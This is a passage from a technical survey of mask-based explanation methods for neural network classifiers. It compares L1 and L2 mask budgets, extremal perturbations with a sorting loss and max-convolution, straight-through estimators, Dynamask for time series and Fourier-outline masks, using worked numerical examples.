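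"A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions" (Macdonald et al., 2019) relaxes the problem by replacing the number of selected parts with the mask's L1 norm.

### A worked example with four parts

Suppose an input has four parts and the score is

$$f(m) = 4m_1 + 3m_2 + 2m_3 + m_4.$$

Keeping everything gives a score of 10. An L1 budget of 2 allows masks whose values are between 0 and 1 and sum to at most 2. These masks form a region with flat faces, so a linear score always has a maximum at one of the corners. A corner is a mask that doesn't lie halfway between two other allowed masks.

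Every corner of this region is binary, because a mask with a partial value always lies halfway between two other allowed masks, and a corner never does. If the mask's sum is below 2, raising or lowering the partial value by the same small amount gives those two masks. If the sum is exactly 2, the mask must contain a second partial value, because one partial value plus zeros and ones can't add up to a whole number. Moving a small amount from one partial value to the other, in either direction, then gives the two masks.

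That leaves the eleven binary masks that keep at most two parts. The best one keeps the two parts with the largest weights, so the solution is $(1,1,0,0)$, with a score of 7. Macdonald and colleagues use the same corners in their 2021 work on Frank-Wolfe methods. Each step of their solver moves towards a binary mask that keeps up to $k$ of the most promising parts.

Without the upper limit of 1, the best mask would be $(2,0,0,0)$, which scores 8 and puts the entire budget on one part. The budget also needs to be a whole number for the mask to be binary, since a budget of 2.5 gives $(1,1,0.5,0)$. Ties can produce partial values too. If the second and third weights were equal, $(1,0.5,0.5,0)$ would score as well as $(1,1,0,0)$.

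Now replace the L1 budget with an L2 budget of $\sqrt{2}$, which also allows exactly two parts at full strength. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the score to the L2 norm of the weights times the L2 norm of the mask:

$$\sum_i g_i m_i \le \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2} = \sqrt{30}\,\sqrt{2} \approx 7.75.$$

The two sides are equal only if the mask is proportional to the weights, which gives about $(1.03, 0.77, 0.52, 0.26)$. The first value is too large, so it has to be clipped to 1. This uses 1 of the squared budget of 2 and leaves 1 for the other three parts. Applying the inequality again to the weights 3, 2 and 1 gives

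$$(m_2,m_3,m_4) = \frac{(3,2,1)}{\sqrt{14}} \approx (0.80,\,0.53,\,0.27).$$

The full mask is about $(1, 0.80, 0.53, 0.27)$. Its score is $4+\sqrt{14}\approx 7.74$ and its L1 norm is about 2.60.

We still need to check that clipping gives the best mask. If the first value is $t$, the inequality gives the score an upper bound of $4t + \sqrt{14}\sqrt{2-t^2}$. The slope of this bound is $4-\sqrt{14}\,t/\sqrt{2-t^2}$, which falls as $t$ grows but is still about 0.26 at $t=1$. The bound therefore increases up to $t=1$, where the mask above attains it.

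The L2 mask has the higher score, but it also has the larger L1 norm. If the L1 budget is raised from 2 to 2.60, the best mask is $(1,1,0.60,0)$, which scores 8.21, compared with 7.74 for the L2 mask. Each kind of mask scores higher when the masks are compared at the same value of its own norm. An experiment that compares masks from the two budgets should therefore report both norms, or convert the masks to the same number of fully kept parts.

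Rounding the L2 mask to a binary one at a threshold of 0.5 gives $(1,1,1,0)$, which keeps three parts although the budget was equivalent to two. Wu and Ghanem (2016) warn in *$\ell_p$-Box ADMM* that, in general, a rounded solution may violate the original constraint and may not even be locally optimal. Keeping the two largest values does recover $(1,1,0,0)$ here, but only because the score is linear.

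For a linear score, the L2 mask has one clear advantage, which is that it shows more about the relative weights of the parts. Its last three values are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, like the weights, whereas the L1 mask only separates the top two parts from the others. Even with an L2 budget of 1, enough for a single part at full strength, the best mask is about $(0.73, 0.55, 0.37, 0.18)$, which keeps all four weights in proportion. Someone who wants to know the parts' relative influence could reasonably prefer the L2 mask, but the L1 mask directly shows which two parts to keep.

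### When the sum of squares equals the sum

Every number between 0 and 1 satisfies $m_i^2 \le m_i$, because $m_i - m_i^2 = m_i(1-m_i)$ and neither factor is negative. Adding up over all the parts gives

$$\sum_i m_i^2 \le \sum_i m_i.$$

For a mask with values between 0 and 1, the sum of the values equals the sum of their squares only if every product $m_i(1-m_i)$ is 0, which means that every value is 0 or 1. If both sums equal $k$, the mask must therefore be binary and keep exactly $k$ parts.

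Inequalities are enough for the same conclusion, provided they point the right way. If the sum is at most $k$ and the sum of squares is at least $k$, then

$$k \le \sum_i m_i^2 \le \sum_i m_i \le k,$$

and all four quantities are equal. So it takes a lower limit on the L2 norm to force a binary mask, while an L2 budget is an upper limit. In the worked example, the upper limit alone led to four non-zero values. Adding an L1 budget of 2 would exclude that mask, but eight half-strength pixels would still satisfy both upper limits for a four-pixel robin mask.

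Wu and Ghanem prove a more general version with a geometric meaning. In a cube with sides from 0 to 1, the corners are the points farthest from the centre. A mask inside the cube is therefore binary exactly when it lies on the sphere through the corners:

$$\sum_i \left(m_i-\tfrac12\right)^2 = \frac n4.$$

Expanding the square turns this equation into $\sum_i m_i^2 = \sum_i m_i$.

Rewriting the binary requirement with smooth functions doesn't make the search easy. The masks $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ both have a sum of squares of 2, but the mask halfway between them has a sum of squares of 1. A search that moves gradually from one binary mask to another has to leave the allowed set or take an indirect route. Wu and Ghanem keep one copy of the solution in the cube and another on the sphere, and gradually bring the two together. For quadratic objectives, they prove convergence to a point that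 meets the standard first-order conditions for an optimum but may not be the best solution overall. They test the method on image segmentation and matching, not on explanations.

The difference between the two sums also measures how far a mask is from binary. It is 2 for the mask with eight half-strength pixels and about 0.60 for the L2 solution in the example. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) adds this difference, $\|m-m^2\|_1$, as a penalty alongside an ordinary L1 penalty on area. It also thresholds the mask but ignores the threshold when computing gradients. Neither step would be necessary if an L1 penalty reliably gave binary masks.

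For a photograph of a dog, Suhail and colleagues obtained a mask that kept about 5 per cent of the pixels and raised the classifier's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. They call such masks minimal, but gradient training can't establish that no smaller mask would suffice. The weight on the L1 penalty ranged from 5.3 to 80 across five example pictures and several networks.

### Why an L1 budget can still give partial values

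The corner argument depends on a linear score. It also works for scores that curve upwards, because a convex function on such a region has a maximum at a corner too. The argument can fail when a part has most of its effect at low strength. Suppose the score in the example is

$$f(m) = 4\sqrt{m_1}+3\sqrt{m_2}+2\sqrt{m_3}+\sqrt{m_4},$$

with an L1 budget of 2. If $u_i=\sqrt{m_i}$, the score becomes $\sum_i g_i u_i$ and the budget becomes $\sum_i u_i^2 \le 2$. This is the L2 problem from before, and its solution is $u \approx (1, 0.80, 0.53, 0.27)$. Squaring these values gives

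$$m = \left(1,\ \tfrac{9}{14},\ \tfrac{4}{14},\ \tfrac{1}{14}\right) \approx (1,\ 0.64,\ 0.29,\ 0.07).$$

The values add up to 2, but three of the four are partial.

Real image features can behave like this. The head pixel that reaches its full effect of 0.40 at a quarter of its strength needs a quarter of an L1 budget of 1. Giving the other three quarters to the lawn pixel adds 0.075, for a total of 0.475, compared with 0.40 from keeping the head pixel alone at full strength.

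The levelling-off of a classifier's final probability doesn't affect the corner argument under a fixed budget, provided the probability always rises with a linear sum of the mask values. The mask that maximises the sum then also maximises the probability. Under a weighted penalty, the levelling-off can change the result, because the size of each gain matters as well as its direction.

Partial values can also arise when parts interact. Suppose two parts contribute only together, so that the score is $0.8\,m_1m_2$. With a budget of 1, keeping either part alone scores 0, while keeping half of each scores 0.2. The budget is too small to keep both parts in full, so the search splits it between them. A user could mistake the result for two weakly important parts, although removing either one completely would reduce the score to 0. Redundant parts favour a binary mask instead. If either part is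 enough, as in $m_1+m_2-m_1m_2$, keeping one in full scores 1, while keeping both at half strength scores 0.75.

Even a linear classifier can produce partial mask values if the objective isn't linear. Both Macdonald papers minimise one such objective, the expected squared change in the score. The mask multiplies the random fill by $1-m_i$, so the variance of the noise that pixel $i$ adds to the score is proportional to $(1-m_i)^2$. Suppose two equally bright pixels have equal weights and independent noise, and the L1 budget is 1. Keeping one pixel and fully replacing the other leaves all the noise variance of one pixel. Keeping both at half strength leaves a quarter of the variance in each, or half in total. The average change in the score is the same for both masks, so the half-strength mask has the lower expected squared change.

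Fong and colleagues write their fixed area as a fixed L1 norm. As these examples show, a fixed L1 norm alone can't keep a relaxed mask binary. They reject an earlier size constraint for this reason and instead compare the sorted mask values with the desired list of zeros and ones.

### How the scale of the mask changes the norm

The square-root example works because squaring turns an L2 limit into an L1 limit. If $q_i=m_i^2$, then

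$$\sum_i m_i^2 \le k \quad\text{means the same as}\quad \sum_i q_i \le k.$$

An L2 budget on $m$ is thus an L1 budget on $q$. If a researcher stored $q$ as the mask and had the operator take its square root before fading the picture, the allowed pictures, their scores and the best picture would stay the same. But the method would appear to use an L1 budget, and the map would show $(1, 0.64, 0.29, 0.07)$ instead of $(1, 0.80, 0.53, 0.27)$.

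For scores that are a sum over parts, a simple rule follows. Suppose each part contributes $g_i m_i^a$ with a positive weight, and the limit is $\sum_i m_i^p\le k$ for a whole number $k$ smaller than the number of parts. With $q_i = m_i^p$, the contribution becomes $g_i q_i^{a/p}$ and the limit becomes an ordinary L1 budget. If $a$ is at least $p$, some binary mask is optimal. If $a$ is smaller than $p$, the first bit of strength in each part is so valuable that every part gets some, and the best mask has partial values. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 with $k=2$ give:

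| Contribution of each part | Limit | Best mask | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_i m_i$ | $\sum_i m_i\le 2$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 7 |
| $g_i m_i$ | $\sum_i m_i^2\le 2$ | (1, 0.80, 0.53, 0.27) | 7.74 |
| $g_i\sqrt{m_i}$ | $\sum_i m_i\le 2$ | (1, 0.64, 0.29, 0.07) | 7.74 |
| $g_i m_i^2$ | $\sum_i m_i^2\le 2$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 7 |

The kind of mask a norm favours depends on how quickly the norm grows with the mask value, compared with how quickly the score does. In the last row, for example, an L2 budget gives a binary mask, so calling L1 the sparse norm and L2 the spread-out one is too simple.

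The perturbation operator determines how much visible detail a given mask value keeps. Fong and colleagues use blur but mention fading to black as an alternative. At mask values of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, fading keeps 75, 50 and 25 per cent of a pattern's contrast. For stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, blur with a maximum of 10 pixels keeps 73, 29 and 6 per cent. A mask with eight pixels at 0.5 therefore has an L1 norm of 4 under both operators but keeps different amounts of visible detail.

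Sometimes the application suggests a natural scale. If a mask multiplies the amplitude of a sound, a value of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the power. For parts of equal power, the squared L2 norm then measures the total power kept, while the L1 norm measures the total amplitude kept. Either could be a sensible limit, depending on what the user wants to control.

Binary masks don't have this ambiguity. A change of scale that keeps 0 and 1 fixed doesn't change a binary mask or its area. The L0 norm of a continuous mask doesn't change either, as long as only zero maps to zero. It is therefore worth reporting the number of parts kept as well as an L1 or L2 norm, although a part kept at a strength of 0.01 counts as much as one kept at a strength of 1.

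The same change of scale appears in the training of sparse networks. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) replaces each network weight $w$ with a product of factors and applies an L2 penalty to the factors. For two factors, $w=\omega_1\omega_2$, the minimum of $\omega_1^2+\omega_2^2$ is $2|w|$, reached when the factors have equal size, so minimising the L2 penalty on the factors amounts to an L1 penalty on the weight. With $D$ factors, the penalty grows like $|w|^{2/D}$, so more than two factors favour zeros more strongly than L1 does. By the rule above, a mask limit that grows like $\sqrt{m_i}$, the equivalent of four factors, would restore the binary solution in the square-root example.

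### Norms on the mask and norms on the picture

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Research on these examples uses the same norms to measure not the size of a mask but the change in the pixels, $\delta = x'-x$, where $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ the altered one. *Now You See It, Now You Dont* (2021), which attacks classifiers of tissue images, compares four limits on this change. L0 limits the proportion of pixels that change, L1 the average absolute change, L2 the root of the average squared change, and L∞ the largest change to any pixel.

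If a mask fades pixels towards a constant colour $\mu$, the change in pixel $i$ is

$$\delta_i = (1-m_i)(\mu-x_i).$$

The pixel-change norm depends on the picture as well as the mask. With a baseline of 0.5, removing a breast pixel of brightness 0.9 changes it by 0.4, while removing a lawn pixel of brightness 0.5 changes nothing. Both removals count as 1 in the mask norm. In the preservation game, the two norms tend to move in opposite directions, because a smaller mask replaces more of the picture and usually changes more pixels.

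A tight L∞ limit can also make removal impossible. If no pixel may change by more than 0.04, the mask value of the breast pixel can't fall below 0.9. The classifier then never receives a picture without the breast, so the experiment measures sensitivity to small changes instead of the effect of removing it.

Small pixel changes are also poor at locating objects. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell ask why the smallest change that alters the label "bird" isn't confined to the bird. One explanation they discuss is that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score. For example, if a linear score has equally large weights on all 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 picture, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the most effective change with a fixed L2 norm spreads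 over every pixel. Each pixel then changes by only 1/224 as much as it could if it were the only one altered, but the total effect on the score is 224 times as large.

Elliott and colleagues discuss a second cause, the rapid growth of some small changes as they pass through the network's layers. They therefore penalise changes in the internal layers as well as keeping the L2 penalty on the pixels. The altered regions became more compact and better aligned with objects. In a test of whether the highest point of the map falls on the labelled object, the success rate on resized pictures rose from 87.1 per cent without the extra penalty to 90.8 per cent with the best choice of layer. They chose that layer by comparing many settings, so the exact gain may be overstated.

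## Forcing a mask to be binary at a fixed area

Fong and colleagues want binary masks because "the best region covering 10 per cent of the picture" is clear only if each pixel is either inside or outside the region. Their method compares regions of equal area, then varies the area to find the smallest region that is enough for the model's output.

### Extremal perturbations

For a picture with $n$ pixels, Fong and colleagues define the best mask of area $a$ as

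$$m_a = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = an} f(\Phi(x;m)),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a set of sufficiently smooth masks. They then choose a threshold $f_0$ for the score and look for the smallest area whose best mask reaches it:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f(\Phi(x;m_a)) \ge f_0\}.$$

The method looks for the best mask at each area, then for the smallest area that is enough. The mask at that area is the extremal perturbation. Sarpong and Commey describe the goal as finding "the smallest mask of area a", but masks of the same area can't differ in size.

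For the robin, a threshold of 0.80 rules out the best three-pixel mask. The extremal perturbation is therefore the four-pixel mask that shows the bird, and $a^*$ is 25 per cent. A threshold of 0.90, the score of the whole picture, would rule out even the best eight-pixel mask, which scores 0.88.

Fong and colleagues use the whole picture's score as the threshold, but small masks are often enough to reach it on real pictures. In the examples in Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*, about four fifths of the pictures needed a mask area of 20 per cent or less. The threshold applies to the raw class score, before the network converts it to a probability. Reaching it doesn't guarantee that the class still scores highest, because the scores of other classes may have risen too.

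### Could a smaller mask do as well?

Fong and colleagues conclude that no mask smaller than the extremal one reaches the threshold. If so, a single mask gives the user information about every smaller one. Running the model once can confirm that the extremal mask reaches the threshold, but there is no check this simple for all the smaller masks.

The conclusion holds only if the search finds the best possible mask at every smaller area, but gradient descent finds only local optima. If a search at 10 per cent fails, there may be no good mask of that size, or the search may have missed it. The hardness results for sufficient sets make it unlikely that any efficient method could always tell these cases apart. The reported area is therefore an upper limit on the smallest sufficient area, and a better search could lower it.

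The result also depends on which areas are tried. Fong and colleagues compute masks for 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of the picture. A result of 20 per cent means that the masks found at 5 and 10 per cent were not enough, but a mask of 12 per cent might have been.

They also state the conclusion for all smaller masks, although the optimisation covers only smooth masks in $\mathcal{M}$. A ragged adversarial mask could be smaller and still score higher. Excluding such masks is sensible, but the conclusion then holds only for the chosen degree of smoothness.

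### Sorting the mask values

The loss that keeps the relaxed mask nearly binary also sets its area. Fong and colleagues considered counting the values close to 1, but this would require a tunable rule for what counts as close. Instead, they sort all the values from smallest to largest and compare the sorted list with a target. If the mask should keep $k$ of $n$ pixels, the target $r_k$ consists of $n-k$ zeros followed by $k$ ones. The loss is the squared distance between the two lists:

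$$R_k(m) = \|\mathrm{sort}(m) - r_k\|_2^2 = \|m\|_2^2 - 2\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} m_i + k.$$

Expanding the square gives the right-hand side, because sorting doesn't change the sum of squares, multiplying by the target keeps only the $k$ largest values, and the target's sum of squares is $k$.

The loss is 0 only for a binary mask that keeps exactly $k$ parts. The mask $(1, 0.80, 0.53, 0.27)$ is the best one under an L2 budget equivalent to two parts. Its sum of squares is 2 and its two largest values add up to about 1.80, so its loss for $k=2$ is $2 - 3.60 + 2 = 0.40$. The robin mask with eight pixels at 0.5 meets an L1 constraint of 4 exactly, but its loss for $k=4$ is $2-4+4=2$.

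The slope of the loss is $2(m_i-1)$ for the $k$ largest values and $2m_i$ for the others, so gradient descent raises the largest values towards 1 and lowers the rest towards 0. Without the score term, a step that halves each value's distance from its target changes the example to about $(1, 0.90, 0.27, 0.13)$ and cuts the loss to 0.10. The software can compute these slopes because it records which pixel each sorted value came from and passes the gradient back to that pixel.

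But the gradient treats the current order as fixed, so it doesn't show what would happen if two pixels changed places in that order. In the example, the third part will rise only if the score pushes it up more strongly than the loss pushes it down, and the loss's push is 1.07 times the weight on the loss. A large weight can therefore settle the choice of parts before the search has compared many alternatives.

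The full objective is to maximise $f(\Phi(x;m)) - \lambda R_k(m)$, which again includes a weight $\lambda$. This weight now controls how strictly the mask must match the user's chosen area, rather than the size of the mask. Fong and colleagues make $\lambda$ as large as the numerical calculations allow and expect it to have little effect on which mask they find.

Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* gives the area penalty a starting weight of 300 and multiplies it by 1.0035 after every step, so it grows to about 4,900 over the default 800 steps. The software averages the squared distances over the pixels, so keeping an extra 1 per cent of the picture at full strength adds 3 points to the penalty at the start and about 49 at the end. Raw class scores may reach only 10 or 20, so the area limit is soft at first and almost rigid by the end.

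### Smoothing that preserves the ones

A binary mask at a fixed area can still be an adversarial pattern of scattered pixels, so the method also needs the mask to be smooth. Ordinary smoothing replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, which turns some of the 0s and 1s into intermediate values. For example, averaging a row of five mask values $(0,1,1,1,0)$ with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives $(0.25, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.25)$. An isolated 1 would fall to 0.5.

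Fong and colleagues replace the average with a maximum, an operation they call max-convolution:

$$m(u) = \max_v\ k(u-v)\,\bar m(v).$$

Here $\bar m$ is the mask before smoothing, and the kernel $k$ is 1 at the centre and decreases with distance. If $k$ is 0.5 one pixel away, the same row becomes $(0.5, 1, 1, 1, 0.5)$. Every 1 stays 1, and the soft edge lies outside the region.

They prove that smoothing never lowers a pixel's value, since one of the candidates in the maximum is that value multiplied by $k(0)=1$. They also prove that the smoothed mask changes no faster from place to place than the kernel does. Moving from one pixel to another changes each candidate by no more than the kernel changes over that distance, so the largest candidate can't change by more than that.

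A maximum passes a gradient only to the winning candidate. Fong and colleagues therefore use a smooth maximum, a weighted average in which larger candidates receive exponentially larger weights. At their setting, two candidates of 1.0 and 0.9 receive weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, and the result is 0.988. Both candidates then receive a gradient, but a value of 1 may end up slightly below 1.

The edges never become fully sharp. Fong and colleagues acknowledge that a difference from the binary target remains "even in the limit", because the mask has to be smooth at its boundaries. In the released software, the kernel is 1 up to 10.5 pixels from its centre and falls to one half at about 23 pixels. The smallest masks are the least binary, because the soft edge takes up more of their area. For example, a mask covering 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel picture has the area of a disc with a radius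 of only 28 pixels, so the soft edge takes up a large share of it.

Fong and colleagues count the soft edge as an advantage, because a mask with a shorter outline has a lower area loss, which favours compact regions. The weight therefore still trades the score against the mask's shape. Suppose the edge covers 2 per cent of the picture and its average squared distance from the target is 0.1. At the software's final weight, the penalty for the edge is about 10 points. An outline 50 per cent longer would add roughly 5 points, enough to affect which region is selected.

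Channels inside a network have no spatial neighbours, so Fong and colleagues can apply the sorting loss to them without smoothing. They studied a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, multiplied each channel by its mask value and searched for masks that kept between 1 and 528 channels. In around two fifths of the supplement's examples, a single channel was enough to match the original class score. We can't tell from the class score alone whether that channel carries most of the evidence or the later layers respond strangely when the other 527 channels are zero.

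### Do scores rise with area?

Fong and colleagues expected that showing the network more of the evidence would raise the score. To test this, they computed masks for the ImageNet validation images and checked whether a larger mask always scored at least as high as a smaller one. This was true for 98.45 per cent of the images. They conclude that the network mostly adds up evidence steadily as more becomes visible.

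The test is weaker than it appears from this figure, because it covers only areas below $a^*$. With the six standard areas, a picture whose smallest sufficient area is 5 or 10 per cent has no two areas to compare, so it passes automatically. This applies to about a third of the pictures in the supplement. For nearly half, $a^*$ is 20 per cent, which leaves only the comparison between 5 and 10 per cent. If these examples are typical, most of the 98.45 per cent comes from pictures with one comparison or none.

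Above $a^*$ the order can fail. The porcupine photograph scored higher at about 15 per cent than as a whole, so its score must fall at some point as the mask grows to cover everything. This can happen because the constraint requires the mask to have exactly the chosen area. Once the mask has covered the useful evidence, it must cover other parts of the image to reach that area, even if doing so lowers the score.

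*Disentangling Where and When* (2026), which explains video classifiers, compares a symmetric area loss, which penalises a mask for being above or below its target, with an upper-bound loss, which penalises only the excess. Under an upper bound, a mask may use less than its budget, so the porcupine search could return the 15 per cent mask even if the user allowed 40 per cent. The best score could then never fall as the budget grew, because every mask allowed at a smaller budget would remain available. A fall in the measured scores would therefore point to a failed search, whereas with an exact area it could also come from the network.

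### Recovering a ranking

A binary mask doesn't rank the parts it keeps, so it has no single highest point. This was a problem when Fong and colleagues tested whether the highest point of a map falls on the labelled object. They computed masks for four areas, from 2.5 to 20 per cent on one dataset and from 1.8 to 10 per cent on another, and added them together. They then blurred the sum with a Gaussian whose standard deviation was 9 per cent of the picture's shorter side. This gives a continuous map whose values depend on how many of the masks include a pixel.

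This count gives a sensible ranking if each mask contains all the smaller ones, because a pixel in all four masks then first appears at the smallest area, and a pixel in only one appears at the largest. But Fong and colleagues optimise each mask separately, so a larger mask need not contain a smaller one. Suppose part A alone scores 0.4, parts B and C score 0.9 together but almost nothing alone, and any other pair scores 0.5. The best single part is A, and the best pair is B and C. Adding the two masks gives each part a count of 1, so the count doesn't rank them.

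*Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) connects the areas by training a single network to produce the mask for any area the user requests. The network takes pixel coordinates as input and is trained with the same sorting loss. The method then searches these masks for the smallest area that still allows an accurate prediction. Although one network produces all the masks, the sorting loss still doesn't require smaller masks to lie inside larger ones.

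Sagemüller and Verdier require the masks to be nested. Their ablation path is a sequence of masks that starts with the whole picture and ends with the baseline. Each pixel's mask value can only fall, and the total amount removed grows at a constant rate. They optimise the whole sequence to keep the score high for as long as possible. Nesting gives a consistent order of removal, but it can exclude the best mask of a particular size. In the example with three parts, a path that keeps B and C at the two-part stage can't keep A at the one-part stage. The method also takes a lot of computation, with about 50 optimisation steps that each require around 20 runs of the classifier.

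### The remaining constants

Fong and colleagues present the area constraint and the smooth masks as a way to remove every tunable setting from the optimisation. Sagemüller and Verdier object that their examples still depend on at least five fixed numbers. The released software supports the objection:

| Setting | Default value | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the area loss | 300, growing by 0.35 per cent per step | How strictly the mask matches the chosen area |
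| Width of the smoothing kernel | 21 pixels | How small or detailed a region can be |
| Spacing of the mask's grid points | 7 pixels | How many values the search adjusts |
| Sharpness of the smooth maximum | 20 | How close the operation is to a true maximum |
| Maximum blur | 20 pixels | What the network receives in removed areas |
| Learning rate and momentum | 0.01 and 0.9 | Which local optimum the search reaches |

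The article describes 1,600 steps in which the area weight doubles twice, while the software defaults to 800 steps in which it grows about sixteenfold. The kernels also differ. The article's printed formula lacks a minus sign, so its kernel would grow with distance instead of falling.

The objection is correct about the wording, but the method still improves on the 2017 one. It uses the same constants for every picture, and none of them sets the mask's area, which the user chooses. The kernel width and the blur matter most, because they determine which regions the search can consider and what counts as removing one. A report of the smallest sufficient area should therefore include both.

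### Binary masks for time series

The sorting loss can work without spatial smoothing on time series. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, introduced Dynamask, which gives a mask value to every feature at every time step. To remove a measurement, it replaces the value with an average of the same feature at nearby times, or blurs it over time. For example, replacing a patient's heart rate at noon with a local average hides a sudden spike but keeps the general level.

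Dynamask optimizes a mask to keep the prediction close to the original one, whereas Fong and colleagues maximize the class score. Raising the score above its original value, as happened with the porcupine, therefore does not improve Dynamask's objective. That objective adds the sorting loss to the prediction error, with an optional penalty on changes in the mask from one time step to the next. Without that penalty, the method does not require soft edges.

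Every mask value starts at 0.5, so a strong area loss at the start would choose which values to push up according to their order in the software's list. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid this by giving the area loss a small initial weight, typically 0.1, and increasing it a thousandfold over about 1,000 steps. The prediction error dominates at first and raises the values of useful measurements. As the area loss takes over, it pulls the values towards 0 and 1 until the mask is almost binary. They also introduce mask entropy to measure sharpness. Entropy is lowest when every value is 0 or 1.

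In one experiment, the researchers had written the model themselves, so they knew exactly which inputs mattered. The model used 5 per cent of the entries in a table of 50 features and 50 time steps. They fitted a mask at each of 50 areas, from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and the error generally levelled off as the area approached 5 per cent. Varying the area can therefore recover roughly the right size when the model ignores all the other inputs. But a real classifier may gain a little from almost every input, so its error may never level off so clearly.

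### Penalties and straight-through gradients

A penalty can make a mask binary without fixing its area. The penalty $|m_i-m_i^2|$ in EXP-CAM pushes each value towards 0 or 1, whichever is closer, regardless of the other values. On its own, it turns $(1,0.80,0.53,0.27)$ into $(1,1,1,0)$, which keeps three parts. The sorting loss with $k=2$ turns the same mask into $(1,1,0,0)$, because it compares the values with each other.

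In EXP-CAM, the mask's size depends on the balance between the L1 penalty and five other terms that preserve the prediction, match the network's internal activations and keep the region compact. Suhail and colleagues also chose a different weight on the binary penalty for each example picture, ranging from 0.3 to 3. Adjusting the weights gives the user a lot of control over how an explanation looks, but it is hard to compare the areas of two masks made with different weights.

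EXP-CAM and its predecessor, *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, also threshold the mask but use a straight-through estimator, which ignores the threshold when computing gradients. The classifier receives only fully kept or fully removed pixels, while the methods adjust a continuous value for each pixel.

The breast pixel with the brightness detector shows the benefit. At a mask value of 0.53, a continuous search would give the classifier a brightness of about 0.71. The detector responds strongly at that brightness, and the slope of the score is 1.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier receives the full pixel and the slope is 0.10, which happens to equal the true difference between keeping the pixel and removing it.

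The estimator can also give misleading gradients. For the head pixel that adds its full 0.40 to the score once it reaches a quarter of its strength, the slope is 0 when the mask keeps the pixel. With no gradient from the score to counter it, an area penalty lowers the continuous value until it crosses the threshold and the pixel is removed. At a mask value of 0, the slope is 1.6, four times the true effect, which pushes the continuous value up again. The mask may therefore switch back and forth even though the pixel is worth keeping.

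This mismatch is the estimator's bias. *Disentangling Where and When*, which uses the estimator to select whole frames of a video, proves a bound on the bias for classifiers whose output is twice continuously differentiable. Networks with ReLU units don't meet this condition because their slopes change abruptly.

A straight-through estimator can also fix the number of parts exactly. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) looks for a set of attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. It learns a continuous value $s$ for each head, sets the $k$ largest to 1 and sets the rest to 0:

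$$m = \mathrm{hard}(s) + s - \mathrm{stopgrad}(s).$$

The last two terms cancel in the forward pass, so the model always runs with exactly $k$ active heads. For example, if the continuous values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and $k=2$, the model receives $(1,1,0,0)$. Stop-gradient makes the last term a constant during backpropagation, so the gradient reaches $s$ through the middle term. Lowering the temperature during training also moves the continuous values closer to 0 or 1.

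This method needs no area loss and leaves no soft edges, so its masks are more strictly binary and fixed in size than those from the sorting loss. It still has the estimator's bias and may settle on a local optimum. It learns one mask from a whole training set, so the result describes the model's behaviour across many inputs rather than its response to a single one.

### Optimising an outline

All these methods adjust a separate value for each part of the input or each point on a grid. Karimzadeh and colleagues instead optimise the outline of a region, and everything inside it belongs to the mask. The outline's distance from a movable centre, $\hat r(\theta)$, varies smoothly with the angle $\theta$ and is given by a Fourier series, a sum of waves of different frequencies. With the five frequencies they use, the outline has only 13 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,024 grid points for a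 224-by-224 picture in Fong and colleagues' software.

For a pixel at distance $\rho$ from the centre, the mask value is

$$m = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\tau[\rho-\hat r(\theta)]\big)}.$$

The printed formula has $\hat r(\theta)-\rho$, which would keep the outside of the region and remove the inside. The number $\tau$ controls how sharp the edge is. If the picture is 2 units wide, a pixel 0.1 units inside the outline has a mask value of about 0.52 at $\tau=1$ and above 0.999 at $\tau=100$. Karimzadeh and colleagues start with $\tau=1$, so that pixels far from the outline still influence it, and raise $\tau$ towards 100 during the run. At $\tau=100$, the mask falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about five pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. The run may stop before $\tau$ reaches 100 if the objective no longer improves, which leaves a softer edge.

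The software can calculate the area directly from the outline, without sorting values. To fix the area, the usual area penalty is replaced with a penalty on the difference between the area and a target. Karimzadeh and colleagues used targets from 10 to 70 per cent to draw a series of outlines like a contour map. Their score measures how closely the network's internal representation of the masked picture matches that of the original, so an area that is sufficient by this score does not necessarily preserve the score for a particular class.

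With so few adjustable numbers, the optimiser can't build the fine patterns that many adversarial masks rely on. But the outline also strongly restricts the mask's shape. A straight line from the centre to any point in the region must stay inside the region, so the mask can't have a hole or a deep notch. If the evidence forms a ring with an outer radius of 40 pixels and an inner radius of 30, the outline must also enclose the empty middle, which makes the mask more than twice as large as the evidence. Several outlines can cover separate objects, but Karimzadeh and colleagues found that long, thin objects remain difficult, and in one example four outlines failed to cover the relevant objects.

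The method was slower despite its simpler description. Karimzadeh and colleagues measured an average of 8.6 seconds per picture for their outlines, compared with 6.1 seconds for Fong and colleagues' masks on the same graphics card. Like any binary mask, the outline doesn't rank the pixels inside it.

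## Fixing the size of a continuous mask with a norm constraint

A binary mask with a fixed area must contain only 0s and 1s, and its values must add up to a set total. If values between 0 and 1 are allowed, only the requirement on the total remains, and simple algorithms can enforce it exactly at every step of the search.

With a norm constraint, the user sets a budget for the mask's size before the search begins, whereas with a penalty, the user doesn't know the size until the search ends.

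### Rate-distortion explanations

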